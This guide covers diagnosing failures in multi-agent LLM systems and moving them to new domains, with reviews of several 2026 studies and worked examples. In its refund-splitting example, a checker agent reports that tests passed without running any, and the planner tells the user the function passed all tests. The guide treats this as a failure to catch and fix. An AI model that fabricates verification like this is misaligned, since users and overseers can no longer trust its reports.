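Without the second term, a lucky recovery would count as a repair. Thirteen current models were asked to choose the step and the replacement action for 62 failures in a simulated online shop. The best, Grok 4.7, achieved an average effect of 51.3 percentage points. These were single-agent runs that failed consistently, so the result could be quite different for failures in a team. Still, a model may find an action that rescues a run even when it can't name the step that people would blame.

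### A diagnosis procedure

1. **Log what each agent read.** Save the task, role prompts, tool lists and model versions. For every message, save its sender, its recipients and the full input behind it. For every tool call, save the arguments, result and status. In the GraphFlow example, only the length of a prompt revealed that a supposedly independent editor had read the other's work.
2. **Find the first wrong step.** Read forward from the start and compare each message with what its author knew at the time. Also mark later steps where an agent should have caught the error. Chen and colleagues blame a checker that misses an error it was supposed to catch, because the run was still recoverable until then.
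3. **Replay from there with one change.** Keep everything before the step as recorded, and use a copy of any database or account that the run can alter.
4. **Repeat both versions.** If the change succeeds in four of five replays and the original in one, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 21% of the time. With eight of ten against two of ten, the figure is about 2%.
5. **Decide what to fix,** using the log and the replays:

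| What they show | What to fix |
|---|---|
| The agent had the information and tools, but its instructions were missing or unclear | Role |
| The information existed but didn't reach the agent, or the run could skip a necessary step | Route |
| The agent requested the right action, but the tool was missing or returned a bad result | Tool |
| The agent had clear instructions, information and working tools and still failed, while a stronger model in its place succeeded | Model |

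6. **Test the fix on other tasks,** including ones that the system used to solve. A change that rescues one run may break others.

### A checker that tested nothing

In one of Cemri and colleagues' traces, an agent that was supposed to run a test instead wrote some output and called it just an example. The planner thanked it for running the test. The following trace is invented but contains the same mistake. An online shop needs a function that splits a refund among the cards a customer paid with. The checker can run code, and its role prompt tells it to test the coder's work.

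| Message | Sender → recipients | Content | Annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User → planner, checker | Split a refund equally among the cards, to the nearest cent. The parts must add up to the refund. | The coder doesn't receive this. |
| 2 | Planner → coder | Divide the refund by the number of cards and round to the cent. | First wrong step: the planner drops the last condition. |
| 3 | Coder → checker | `return [round(refund / cards, 2)] * cards` | Follows message 2. A $10.00 refund on three cards becomes three parts of $3.33, or $9.99. |
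| 4 | Checker → planner | Sample output: 3 tests passed. Approved. | The log contains no tool call. This is MAST's "no or incomplete verification". |
| 5 | Planner → user | The function is ready and has passed all tests. | The planner treats the sample as a result. |

The developer suspects messages 2 and 4, and replays the run ten times from each, with and without a change:

| Replay from | Change | Correct functions |
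|---|---|---|
| Message 2 | None | 2 of 10 |
| Message 2 | The planner includes the missing condition | 8 of 10 |
| Message 4 | None | 0 of 10 |
| Message 4 | The checker runs the function on $10.00 and three cards | 9 of 10 |

Either change makes the run succeed, so arguing about which agent was responsible would not help. The routing should be fixed first, so that the coder receives the user's original request along with the planner's instructions. Correcting the planner's wording for this task alone would not stop the planner from dropping a different condition next time.

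The checker's role prompt already includes a request for tests. Stronger wording might help, but Cemri and colleagues found that many verifiers made only superficial checks even when prompted to be thorough. A more dependable fix is to change the route here too, so that the program runs the tests and accepts an approval only if they pass. There is no reason yet to buy a stronger model, because the current one usually corrected the function once it had a real test result.

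However, the replay from message 4 gave the checker a well-chosen test. Without it, the checker might have tried $9.00 on three cards, which passes. MetaGPT's tests for a chess program similarly checked that pieces could make certain legal moves, but not that the program refused illegal ones. The shop's tests should therefore cover every condition in the user's request, including refunds that don't divide evenly.

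## Moving a system to a new domain

Much of what makes a multi-agent system work in one domain is specific to that domain. For example, a test that the parts of a refund add up is useful only to a business that pays refunds. A developer who wants to reuse the system has to find these domain-specific parts first. The shop's support desk has six kinds of these parts.

| Part | In the shop | What can go wrong elsewhere |
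|---|---|---|
| Role prompts | The support agent answers questions about orders | It treats every message as a question about an order |
| Labels and routes | Billing, Refund, Sales and Support each lead to an agent | A new kind of request gets the nearest old label |
| Tools | The billing agent can look up payments | The new domain's database is missing, or an agent keeps access it shouldn't have |
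| Answer format | One label per message | A message about two problems loses one of them |
| Checker | A test that refunds add up | Wrong answers pass, because their mistakes are of another kind |
| Stopping rule | The run ends when an agent has replied | The run ends before a person has seen something urgent |

Any of these faults can occur without causing an error message. *Transfer* means using a system designed or tuned for one domain on tasks from another without redesigning it. The usual claim is that multi-agent systems transfer poorly.

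### Two search methods in six domains

*Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (So et al., April 2026) tested this claim using AFlow, which builds a workflow up from a single call, and AgentDropout, which prunes a full group of agents. AgentDropout doesn't change the agents' role prompts, so the study first used a third method, AgentInit, to write them. In AgentInit, a planner drafts possible agents and an observer criticizes the drafts. AgentInit then picks a team whose members are relevant to the task and different from one another.

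The researchers used each method to tune a separate system for each of six domains, with 100 training questions for AFlow and 60 for AgentDropout. The domains were law (choosing the ruling that a citation refers to), detective puzzles, the multi-hop questions of MuSiQue, university science, mathematics, and the true-or-false questions of StrategyQA. They then ran every system, unchanged, on all six tests. They ran the whole experiment three times with the open model GPT-oss-20B and three times with Qwen3-30B.

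These are the average scores for AgentDropout with GPT-oss-20B, in percent. The diagonal holds the home scores.

| Tuned on | Law | Detective | Multi-hop | Science | Mathematics | True-or-false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 63.5 | 44.2 | 57.4 | 41.8 | 65.5 | 70.0 |
| Detective | 53.4 | 47.9 | 53.8 | 35.8 | 54.4 | 19.5 |
| Multi-hop | 63.2 | 49.0 | 58.4 | 40.1 | 65.4 | 73.8 |
| Science | 61.8 | 34.2 | 54.9 | 38.9 | 62.8 | 47.5 |
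| Mathematics | 62.2 | 47.2 | 57.5 | 36.9 | 63.8 | 75.1 |
| True-or-false | 0.6 | 0.5 | 41.5 | 0.1 | 15.7 | 72.5 |

The system tuned on true-or-false questions scored 72.5% on those questions, but only 0.6% on law and 0.1% on science. A milder example from So and colleagues is the law system, which scored 63.5% on law and averaged 55.8% on the other five tests. Most of this drop, which they call a marked decline, reflects the greater average difficulty of the other tests, since the systems tuned for them averaged only 56.3%, about half a point more than the law system.

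To measure how much a system loses by moving to a new domain, one has to compare scores within a column, where every system answers the same questions. In four of the six columns, at least one system tuned for another domain beat the one tuned for that column's domain. With AFlow, this happened in five of the six, and on science all five systems tuned for other domains beat the one tuned for science. One of five systems can come out ahead by luck, so the average gap is a fairer measure. The next table gives, in percentage points, each system's average score on the other domains' tests minus the average score of the systems tuned for those tests.

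| Tuned on | AgentDropout, GPT-oss | AFlow, GPT-oss | AgentDropout, Qwen3 | AFlow, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | −0.5 | +1.9 | +2.7 | +0.1 |
| Detective | −16.0 | −1.4 | −23.4 | +5.8 |
| Multi-hop | +1.0 | −5.2 | −13.1 | +1.5 |
| Science | −9.0 | −2.5 | −9.5 | −2.7 |
| Mathematics | −0.5 | −6.1 | −4.2 | −5.0 |
| True-or-false | −42.8 | −9.4 | −41.0 | −3.3 |

These gaps are based on the averages of the three runs, which differ from the paper's summary in a few Qwen3 cells. Eighteen of the 24 gaps are losses, which partly supports the claim, but the median of all 24 is a loss of only about 4 points. The law systems lost almost nothing with either method or model.

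Scores can vary widely between runs even in the domain a system was built for. AFlow's mathematics system with Qwen3 scored 63.4%, 27.0% and 62.2% on mathematics in its three runs, so a gap of a few points is little evidence of a difference between domains. The experiment also has no single-agent or majority-vote baseline, so it can't show whether any of these systems was worth moving to a new domain.

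So and colleagues suggest tuning on a mix of domains instead. With GPT-oss-20B and AgentDropout, a system tuned on questions from all six domains came within 6 points of the system tuned on the test's own domain on every test, and beat it on three. With Qwen3, the same approach scored 70.0% on law but less than 13% on four of the other tests. These results are poor evidence for mixing, though it may still be sensible. Using more training questions from one domain didn't help much either. Going from 60 to 200 questions changed AgentDropout's average on the other tests by between −4.3 and +1.2 points, depending on the domain.

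### How much of the loss is answer format

The role prompt for the last agent in the true-or-false system requires "a strict boolean", meaning True, False, Yes or No, and none of these can be a correct answer on a multiple-choice test. Picking options at random would have scored far higher than the system's 0.6% on law, so weak legal reasoning alone can't explain the score.

The same argument applies in the other direction. The detective system scored 19.5% on true-or-false questions, where guessing would score about 50%. Its last agent must output option letters, and these questions have no options. The multi-hop system with Qwen3 scored 13.2% on the same questions.

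Output format doesn't explain everything. The law system's last agent also has to output an option number, yet that system scored 70.0% on true-or-false questions. Evidently its agents departed from the instruction, or the answer was conveyed some other way. The true-or-false system likewise got 41.5% of multi-hop questions right, though their answers are mostly names and phrases. A direct test, which So and colleagues don't report, would replace only the last agent's prompt and keep the other four agents unchanged.

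The AFlow prompts show how closely a search can fit its sample. The published science workflow forbids units, and the mathematics workflow has three prompts that round to one, two and three decimal places. One prompt in the multi-hop workflow tells the model to replace a numeric answer with the name of the highest mountain in the text. That instruction may have fixed the answer to a single training question, but it would make any calculation that followed it fail.

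AFlow's published law workflow, by contrast, has only one prompt, "Solve it." It transfers well because it contains hardly anything about law, as So and colleagues also notice. They suggest that such plain workflows do well without much collaboration. A system with a good transfer score may therefore be barely multi-agent.

### Overfitting and illusory coordination

So and colleagues call the loss of accuracy *topological overfitting*. They use "topology" for the role prompts as well as the connections, and suggest that the search fits both too closely to the training tasks.

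The second term, *illusory coordination*, describes systems that stay accurate even though their agents no longer work together as designed. The final answer can still be right if the model is strong enough. In one example, a "Legal Text Extractor" received a question about an engine's efficiency and started calculating. In another, a validator solved the problem again instead of checking the answer it was given.

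GPT-oss-120B labeled 100 logs using Cemri and colleagues' failure taxonomy, and 59.1% of the failures involved roles or connections. That doesn't show that the change of domain caused them. One of these failure types, repeating finished steps, was the most common failure in Cemri and colleagues' own data, whose systems had not been moved to a new domain.

To measure coordination, the researchers devised two scores. Both use an *embedding* $e$, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The cosine of two embeddings is near 1 for very similar texts and near 0 for unrelated ones. *Role alignment* for agent $i$, with role prompt $p_i$ and output $y_i$, is

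$$R_i = \cos\big(e(p_i), e(y_i)\big) \times \Big(1 - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \cos\big(e(y_i), e(y_j)\big)\Big)$$

where $K$ is the number of agents. The score is high when the output resembles the agent's own role prompt and differs from what the other agents wrote.

The score rewards shared vocabulary. Suppose that in the original domain, an extractor's output has a similarity of 0.6 to its role prompt and 0.4 to the other outputs, which gives a score of $0.6 \times (1 - 0.4) = 0.36$. On a physics question, the similarity to a prompt full of legal terms might drop to 0.2 and the score to 0.12, even if the agent isolates the question and the options just as well. The score also penalizes agents for agreeing, even when they agree on the right answer.

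*Connection significance* is meant to capture whether messages matter. Let $x_1, \dots, x_m$ be the messages agent $i$ receives and $q$ the question. Each message gets a weight and a sign:

$$\alpha_\ell = \frac{e^{\cos(x_\ell, y_i)}}{\sum_{z} e^{\cos(z, y_i)}}, \qquad O_i = \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \alpha_\ell\, s_\ell$$

The sum over $z$ includes the messages, the role prompt and the question, and each cosine compares the embeddings of two texts. The sign $s_\ell$ is $+1$ if a model judges the message useful and $-1$ if not. A score near zero means, according to So and colleagues, that the message had little effect, and a negative score means that it was influential but unhelpful.

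The weights hardly distinguish a message the agent copies from one it ignores. For example, if there is one message, and the role prompt and the question each have a similarity of 0.1 to the output, the message gets a weight of 0.53 when the agent practically copies it (similarity 0.9) and 0.31 when the agent ignores it completely (similarity 0). Most of the score therefore depends on the sign, and the judge is prompted to assess only whether the message *could* help the next agent, not whether it did.

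By these measures, the law system appears to coordinate poorly on science. Its role alignment there is 22% of its value on law and its connection significance is strongly negative, yet it is more accurate than the system tuned on science. Across the six tests, the correlation between accuracy and either measure lies between −0.10 and 0.12. From this, So and colleagues conclude that accuracy hides bad coordination. But the same numbers would appear if the measures didn't capture what makes a system accurate. With Qwen3, the multi-hop system's connection significance is negative even in its original domain, which is hard to attribute to a change of domain.

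The suspicion behind the term is still reasonable, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's placebo messages, which are about other questions, would be a simpler check on whether agents use each other's work.

### Roles matter more than connections

So and colleagues also took AgentDropout systems tuned for their home domain and replaced either the connections or the roles with ones from other domains.

| Test | Home-tuned | Foreign connections | Foreign roles |
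|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 63.5% | −0.6 | −15.2 |
| Detective | 47.9% | +2.8 | −13.4 |
| Multi-hop | 58.4% | −5.4 | −10.0 |
| Science | 38.9% | −0.2 | −8.6 |
| Mathematics | 63.8% | −2.5 | −12.2 |
| True-or-false | 72.5% | −1.5 | −18.6 |

Using roles from another domain lowered scores by 8.6 to 18.6 points, while using connections from another domain had effects ranging from a 5.4-point loss to a 2.8-point gain. The connections clearly mattered only on multi-hop questions, where one agent has to find a fact before another can use it. Their small effect elsewhere fits the finding that AgentDropout's learned pruning did about as well as random pruning. If the exact connections make little difference in the original domain, replacing them with connections from another domain can't lower scores much.

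The format problem probably also affects the figures for roles. If each figure is an average over five foreign sets of roles, and the true-or-false roles do as badly on each subject as the whole true-or-false system did, that one set would account for 12.6 of the 15.2 points lost on law and 7.8 of the 8.6 lost on science. Foreign roles with a suitable answer format might lower scores by only a few points.

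### Systems that transferred better

#### A router trained on code

Su and colleagues built DAAO, a difficulty-aware system that chooses operators and models for each question. They trained one version on mathematics and another on programming, and tested both on hard problems from MATH. The mathematics version solved 55.37% and the programming version 54.46%, a difference of four or five problems on a test of roughly 500.

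They nevertheless describe the programming version as overfitted to its domain, because it scored 94.65% on programming and only 54.46% on mathematics. This is the same mistake as comparing across a row. MATH is the harder test, and even the version trained on it scored barely higher on it.

DAAO was less tied to its original domain than So and colleagues' systems, because it learns when to use general operators such as debate, review and step-by-step reasoning, none of which is specific to programming. On MATH, the programming version also scored well above self-consistency with the best single model tested (48.7%), though it could use four models and the comparison did not control for token use.

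#### Recombining learned parts

CapFlow learns what successful workflows have in common. Wang and colleagues collected more than 180 workflows for programming, mathematics and reading questions, along with a record of which questions each one solved. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to write a suitable workflow for a new question. GPT-4o-mini then runs that workflow.

The small model has eight sets of weight adjustments, called *capability bases*. For each question $q$, a further network mixes three of them into the model's original weights $M$:

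$$M(q) = M + \sum_{k} \alpha_k(q)\, \Delta B_k$$

Here $\Delta B_k$ is the $k$-th set of adjustments and $\alpha_k(q)$ is its share in the mix, which is zero for the five sets not chosen. Training removes one set at a time and measures how much less likely the model becomes to write a workflow that worked. The network then learns to choose the sets whose removal lowers that likelihood.

| Test | Vote | AFlow, searched on this test | CapFlow, trained on this domain | CapFlow, held out |
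|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 82.1 | 85.9 | 88.1 | 86.4 |
| HumanEval | 92.4 | 93.9 | 96.2 | 93.9 |
| GSM8K | 90.2 | 93.9 | 95.0 | 92.5 |
| MATH | 53.7 | 57.4 | 59.9 | 54.3 |
| SciBench (science) | 27.3 | 41.4 | – | 41.6 |
| GPQA (science) | 36.0 | 42.2 | – | 42.4 |

CapFlow never trained on science, but it matched AFlow workflows that a search had tuned for the same science tests. When MATH was held out of training, CapFlow's score on it fell by 5.5 points, leaving it barely ahead of the vote. It is unclear how much was held out, because the paper's text describes leaving out one dataset at a time, while its table describes leaving out the whole domain. If only one dataset was left out, CapFlow still trained on GSM8K before its test on MATH, which would make the 5.5-point drop more worrying.

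#### Lessons stored from earlier runs

The most consistent gains come from *AutoRefine* (Qiu, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Their system compares failed runs with successful ones and stores what it learns in one of three forms. A *rule* governs one decision, such as stopping once an object is in place. A *skill* is a procedure that the main agent follows. A *subagent* does a separate job with its own working notes, such as comparing every hotel on a list before choosing one.

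In one experiment with GPT-5.6 Terra, lessons were collected in five business domains, including finance and healthcare, and each collection was tested in all five. All 25 combinations scored higher than the same system without stored lessons. The average gain was 14.2 points when the lessons came from the same domain and 7.0 when they came from another. In one domain, document processing, lessons from healthcare helped slightly more than the domain's own (10.1 against 9.7 points).

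This move is easier than most that developers face, because the benchmark keeps the structure of the workflow and changes the companies, products and other things it deals with. The 166 tasks average only about 33 per domain, so the individual gains are uncertain, though 25 out of 25 is a convincing pattern.

AutoRefine is only partly a multi-agent system, because one agent does most of the work and the rules and skills are added to its instructions. On a separate travel-planning test, the stored collection had nine rules, three skills and three subagents. Removing the skills lowered success by 20.0 points, removing the subagents by 8.3 and removing the rules by 1.1. Qiu and colleagues don't report the same breakdown for the transfer results, so the subagents may have contributed little or nothing to them. The safest conclusion is that written procedures transfer, regardless of which agent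 carries them out.

#### A learned starting graph

In *Learning Transferable Topology Priors for Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration Across Domains*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to transfer the connections between agents. They first run AgentDropout on training questions from several domains and save the resulting graphs. A small network called TopoPrior learns from these graphs to propose one for a new question, choosing from 13 fixed roles and adding the links it predicts are likely. A training penalty discourages it from relying on features that identify the domain. An existing search method then refines the proposed graph.

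With Llama 3 8B on MMLU, adding TopoPrior raised the accuracy of four search methods by 1.6 to 3.0 points and cut the tokens used per question by up to 40%. Preparing the training graphs took about 120 million tokens, and TopoPrior saves 322 tokens per question, so it reduces total token use only after roughly 373,000 questions. Stopping AgentDropout halfway through its search produces training graphs with fewer tokens, but the best of the four methods then scored 64.3% with TopoPrior, below the 65.6% it had reached without it.

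These tests don't cover the hardest part of moving a system to a new domain. The main results are for domains in the training data, and every question is multiple choice, so the answer format never changes. The results on astrophysics and genetics are more relevant because none of the 13 roles specializes in either field. TopoPrior scored 73.5% and 64.3% on them, and adding a specialist role raised the scores to only 74.1% and 65.1%. A broad role such as "natural science expert" may be good enough in a new field, which would make it a better starting point than a role written for a single field.

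### How to port a system

Together, these results suggest adapting the answer format first, then the agents' roles, and changing the connections between agents only once there is evidence that they work poorly.

1. **Try one agent in the new domain,** as for any new task. Kim and colleagues' centralized team helped on financial analysis and did badly at crafting items in Minecraft, so the reason for having a team may not have moved with the system.
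2. **List the six kinds of part** from the start of this section's table: role prompts, labels and routes, tools, answer format, checker and stopping rule. Mark each item as keep, replace or delete. Include prompts that a search wrote, and delete any instruction that nobody can explain.
3. **Replace the answer format.** Write down every type of answer the new domain needs, including "none of these". Run the old system with the new format on 20 examples and count the answers that no user could accept. Until that count is near zero, other scores mean little.
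4. **Rewrite the roles as jobs.** "Find the facts that limit the possible answers" can survive a move, and "extract the clues to the crime" can't. Remove each agent in turn, and keep only those whose removal makes the results worse.
5. **Keep the connections, then check who needs what.** Change a link when an agent lacks information that another one has, or receives information it isn't allowed to see.
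6. **Build a new checker and test it on wrong answers.** Ask someone who knows the domain for 20 mistakes that would matter, and see how many the checker catches.
7. **Replay old cases after every change.**
8. **Run an acceptance test on new examples,** against one agent and a vote.

For step 7, AutoRefine has a strict rule. Let $C$ be the failures that a change should repair and $P$ a set of cases that already work. If $y(x)$ is the result on case $x$ before the change and $y'(x)$ the result after it, the program accepts the change only if

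$$\sum_{x \in C} \big[y'(x) - y(x)\big] > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad y'(x) \geq y(x) \text{ for every } x \in P$$

Without this replay test, success in travel planning fell from 80.6% to 64.4%. With the test but without the cases in $P$, it was 70.0%.

The rule can be too strict for systems whose results vary between runs. Suppose $P$ has 30 cases, and each independently succeeds 90% of the time. A harmless change would pass all 30 with probability $0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$. It is better to reserve the strict rule for mistakes that must never happen, and to compare totals over several runs for the rest.

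Step 8 follows the same rules as testing a debate against a vote, and the single agent also gets the new answer format and checker. Before the test, evaluators should decide how large a lead would justify the extra work of running a graph, and which mistakes would rule a system out whatever its average score. If the ported graph doesn't beat both baselines, they should deploy the simpler system.

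### From support desk to legal intake

Suppose a small law firm handles employment, housing and family cases and wants to sort the messages from its website with a copy of the shop's repaired support desk. One of the first messages reads, "My landlord changed the locks yesterday. I also lost my job last week, and they want me to sign something by Friday."

The shop's developer had restricted the triage agent to four labels and sent anything else to a person. This was a sound fix in the shop. At the law firm, the triage agent still has to choose Billing, Refund, Sales or Support, so the fallback to a person is never used. The agent chooses Support, the support agent writes a friendly reply about opening hours, and the run ends normally.

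A port like the one described above changes nearly everything except the general layout, in which one agent reads the message and the program routes it.

| Part | Change for the law firm |
|---|---|
| Answer format | A list of matters instead of one label, plus the client's name, the other parties, any deadline, and the sentence that mentions it |
| Labels | Employment, housing, family, and "none of these" |
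| Role prompts | The triage agent extracts facts. The three specialist agents ask for missing ones, and none of them gives legal advice |
| Tools | Access to payments goes. The program, not an agent, searches the client register |
| Routes | The program first checks whether the firm already acts for another party. Urgent messages then go to a lawyer, and the rest to one specialist per matter |
| Checker | The program confirms that the quoted sentence is in the message and that the deadline is a real date |
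| Stopping rule | The run ends when all fields are complete, or after three questions to the client. In both cases a person receives the result |

The message now produces two matters and a Friday deadline. The firm's register has no entry for the landlord or the employer, so the program passes the message to a lawyer the same day. The changed locks are just as urgent but have no deadline. The triage agent would miss them if it judged urgency only by dates, so the firm's lawyers have to list the situations that can't wait, such as an eviction or a threat of violence.

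For the acceptance test, two lawyers label 200 new messages, 60 of them urgent. Suppose the results look like this:

| System | All fields right | Urgent messages missed | Tokens per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ported desk | 171 of 200 | 2 of 60 | 9,000 |
| One agent with the same fields | 168 of 200 | 3 of 60 | 3,000 |
| Vote over three such agents, field by field | 176 of 200 | 1 of 60 | 9,000 |

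The desk leads the single agent by 1.5 points. If the desk alone was right on 15 messages and the single agent alone on 12, the 95% interval runs from −3.6 to +6.6 points, so the lead may be due to chance. The vote did better than the desk with the same number of tokens. The firm therefore has no reason to keep the three specialist agents. It can give one agent three lists of questions and use the vote if the extra accuracy is worth the cost.

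None of the three systems is ready to sort urgent messages by itself, since each missed at least one. Even after a repair, a perfect score on 60 new urgent messages would only show, with 95% confidence, that the system misses fewer than about 5% of urgent messages, because $0.95^{60} \approx 0.05$. Showing a miss rate below 1% would take about 300 urgent messages without a miss. Until the firm has collected that many, a lawyer should read every message on the day it arrives.
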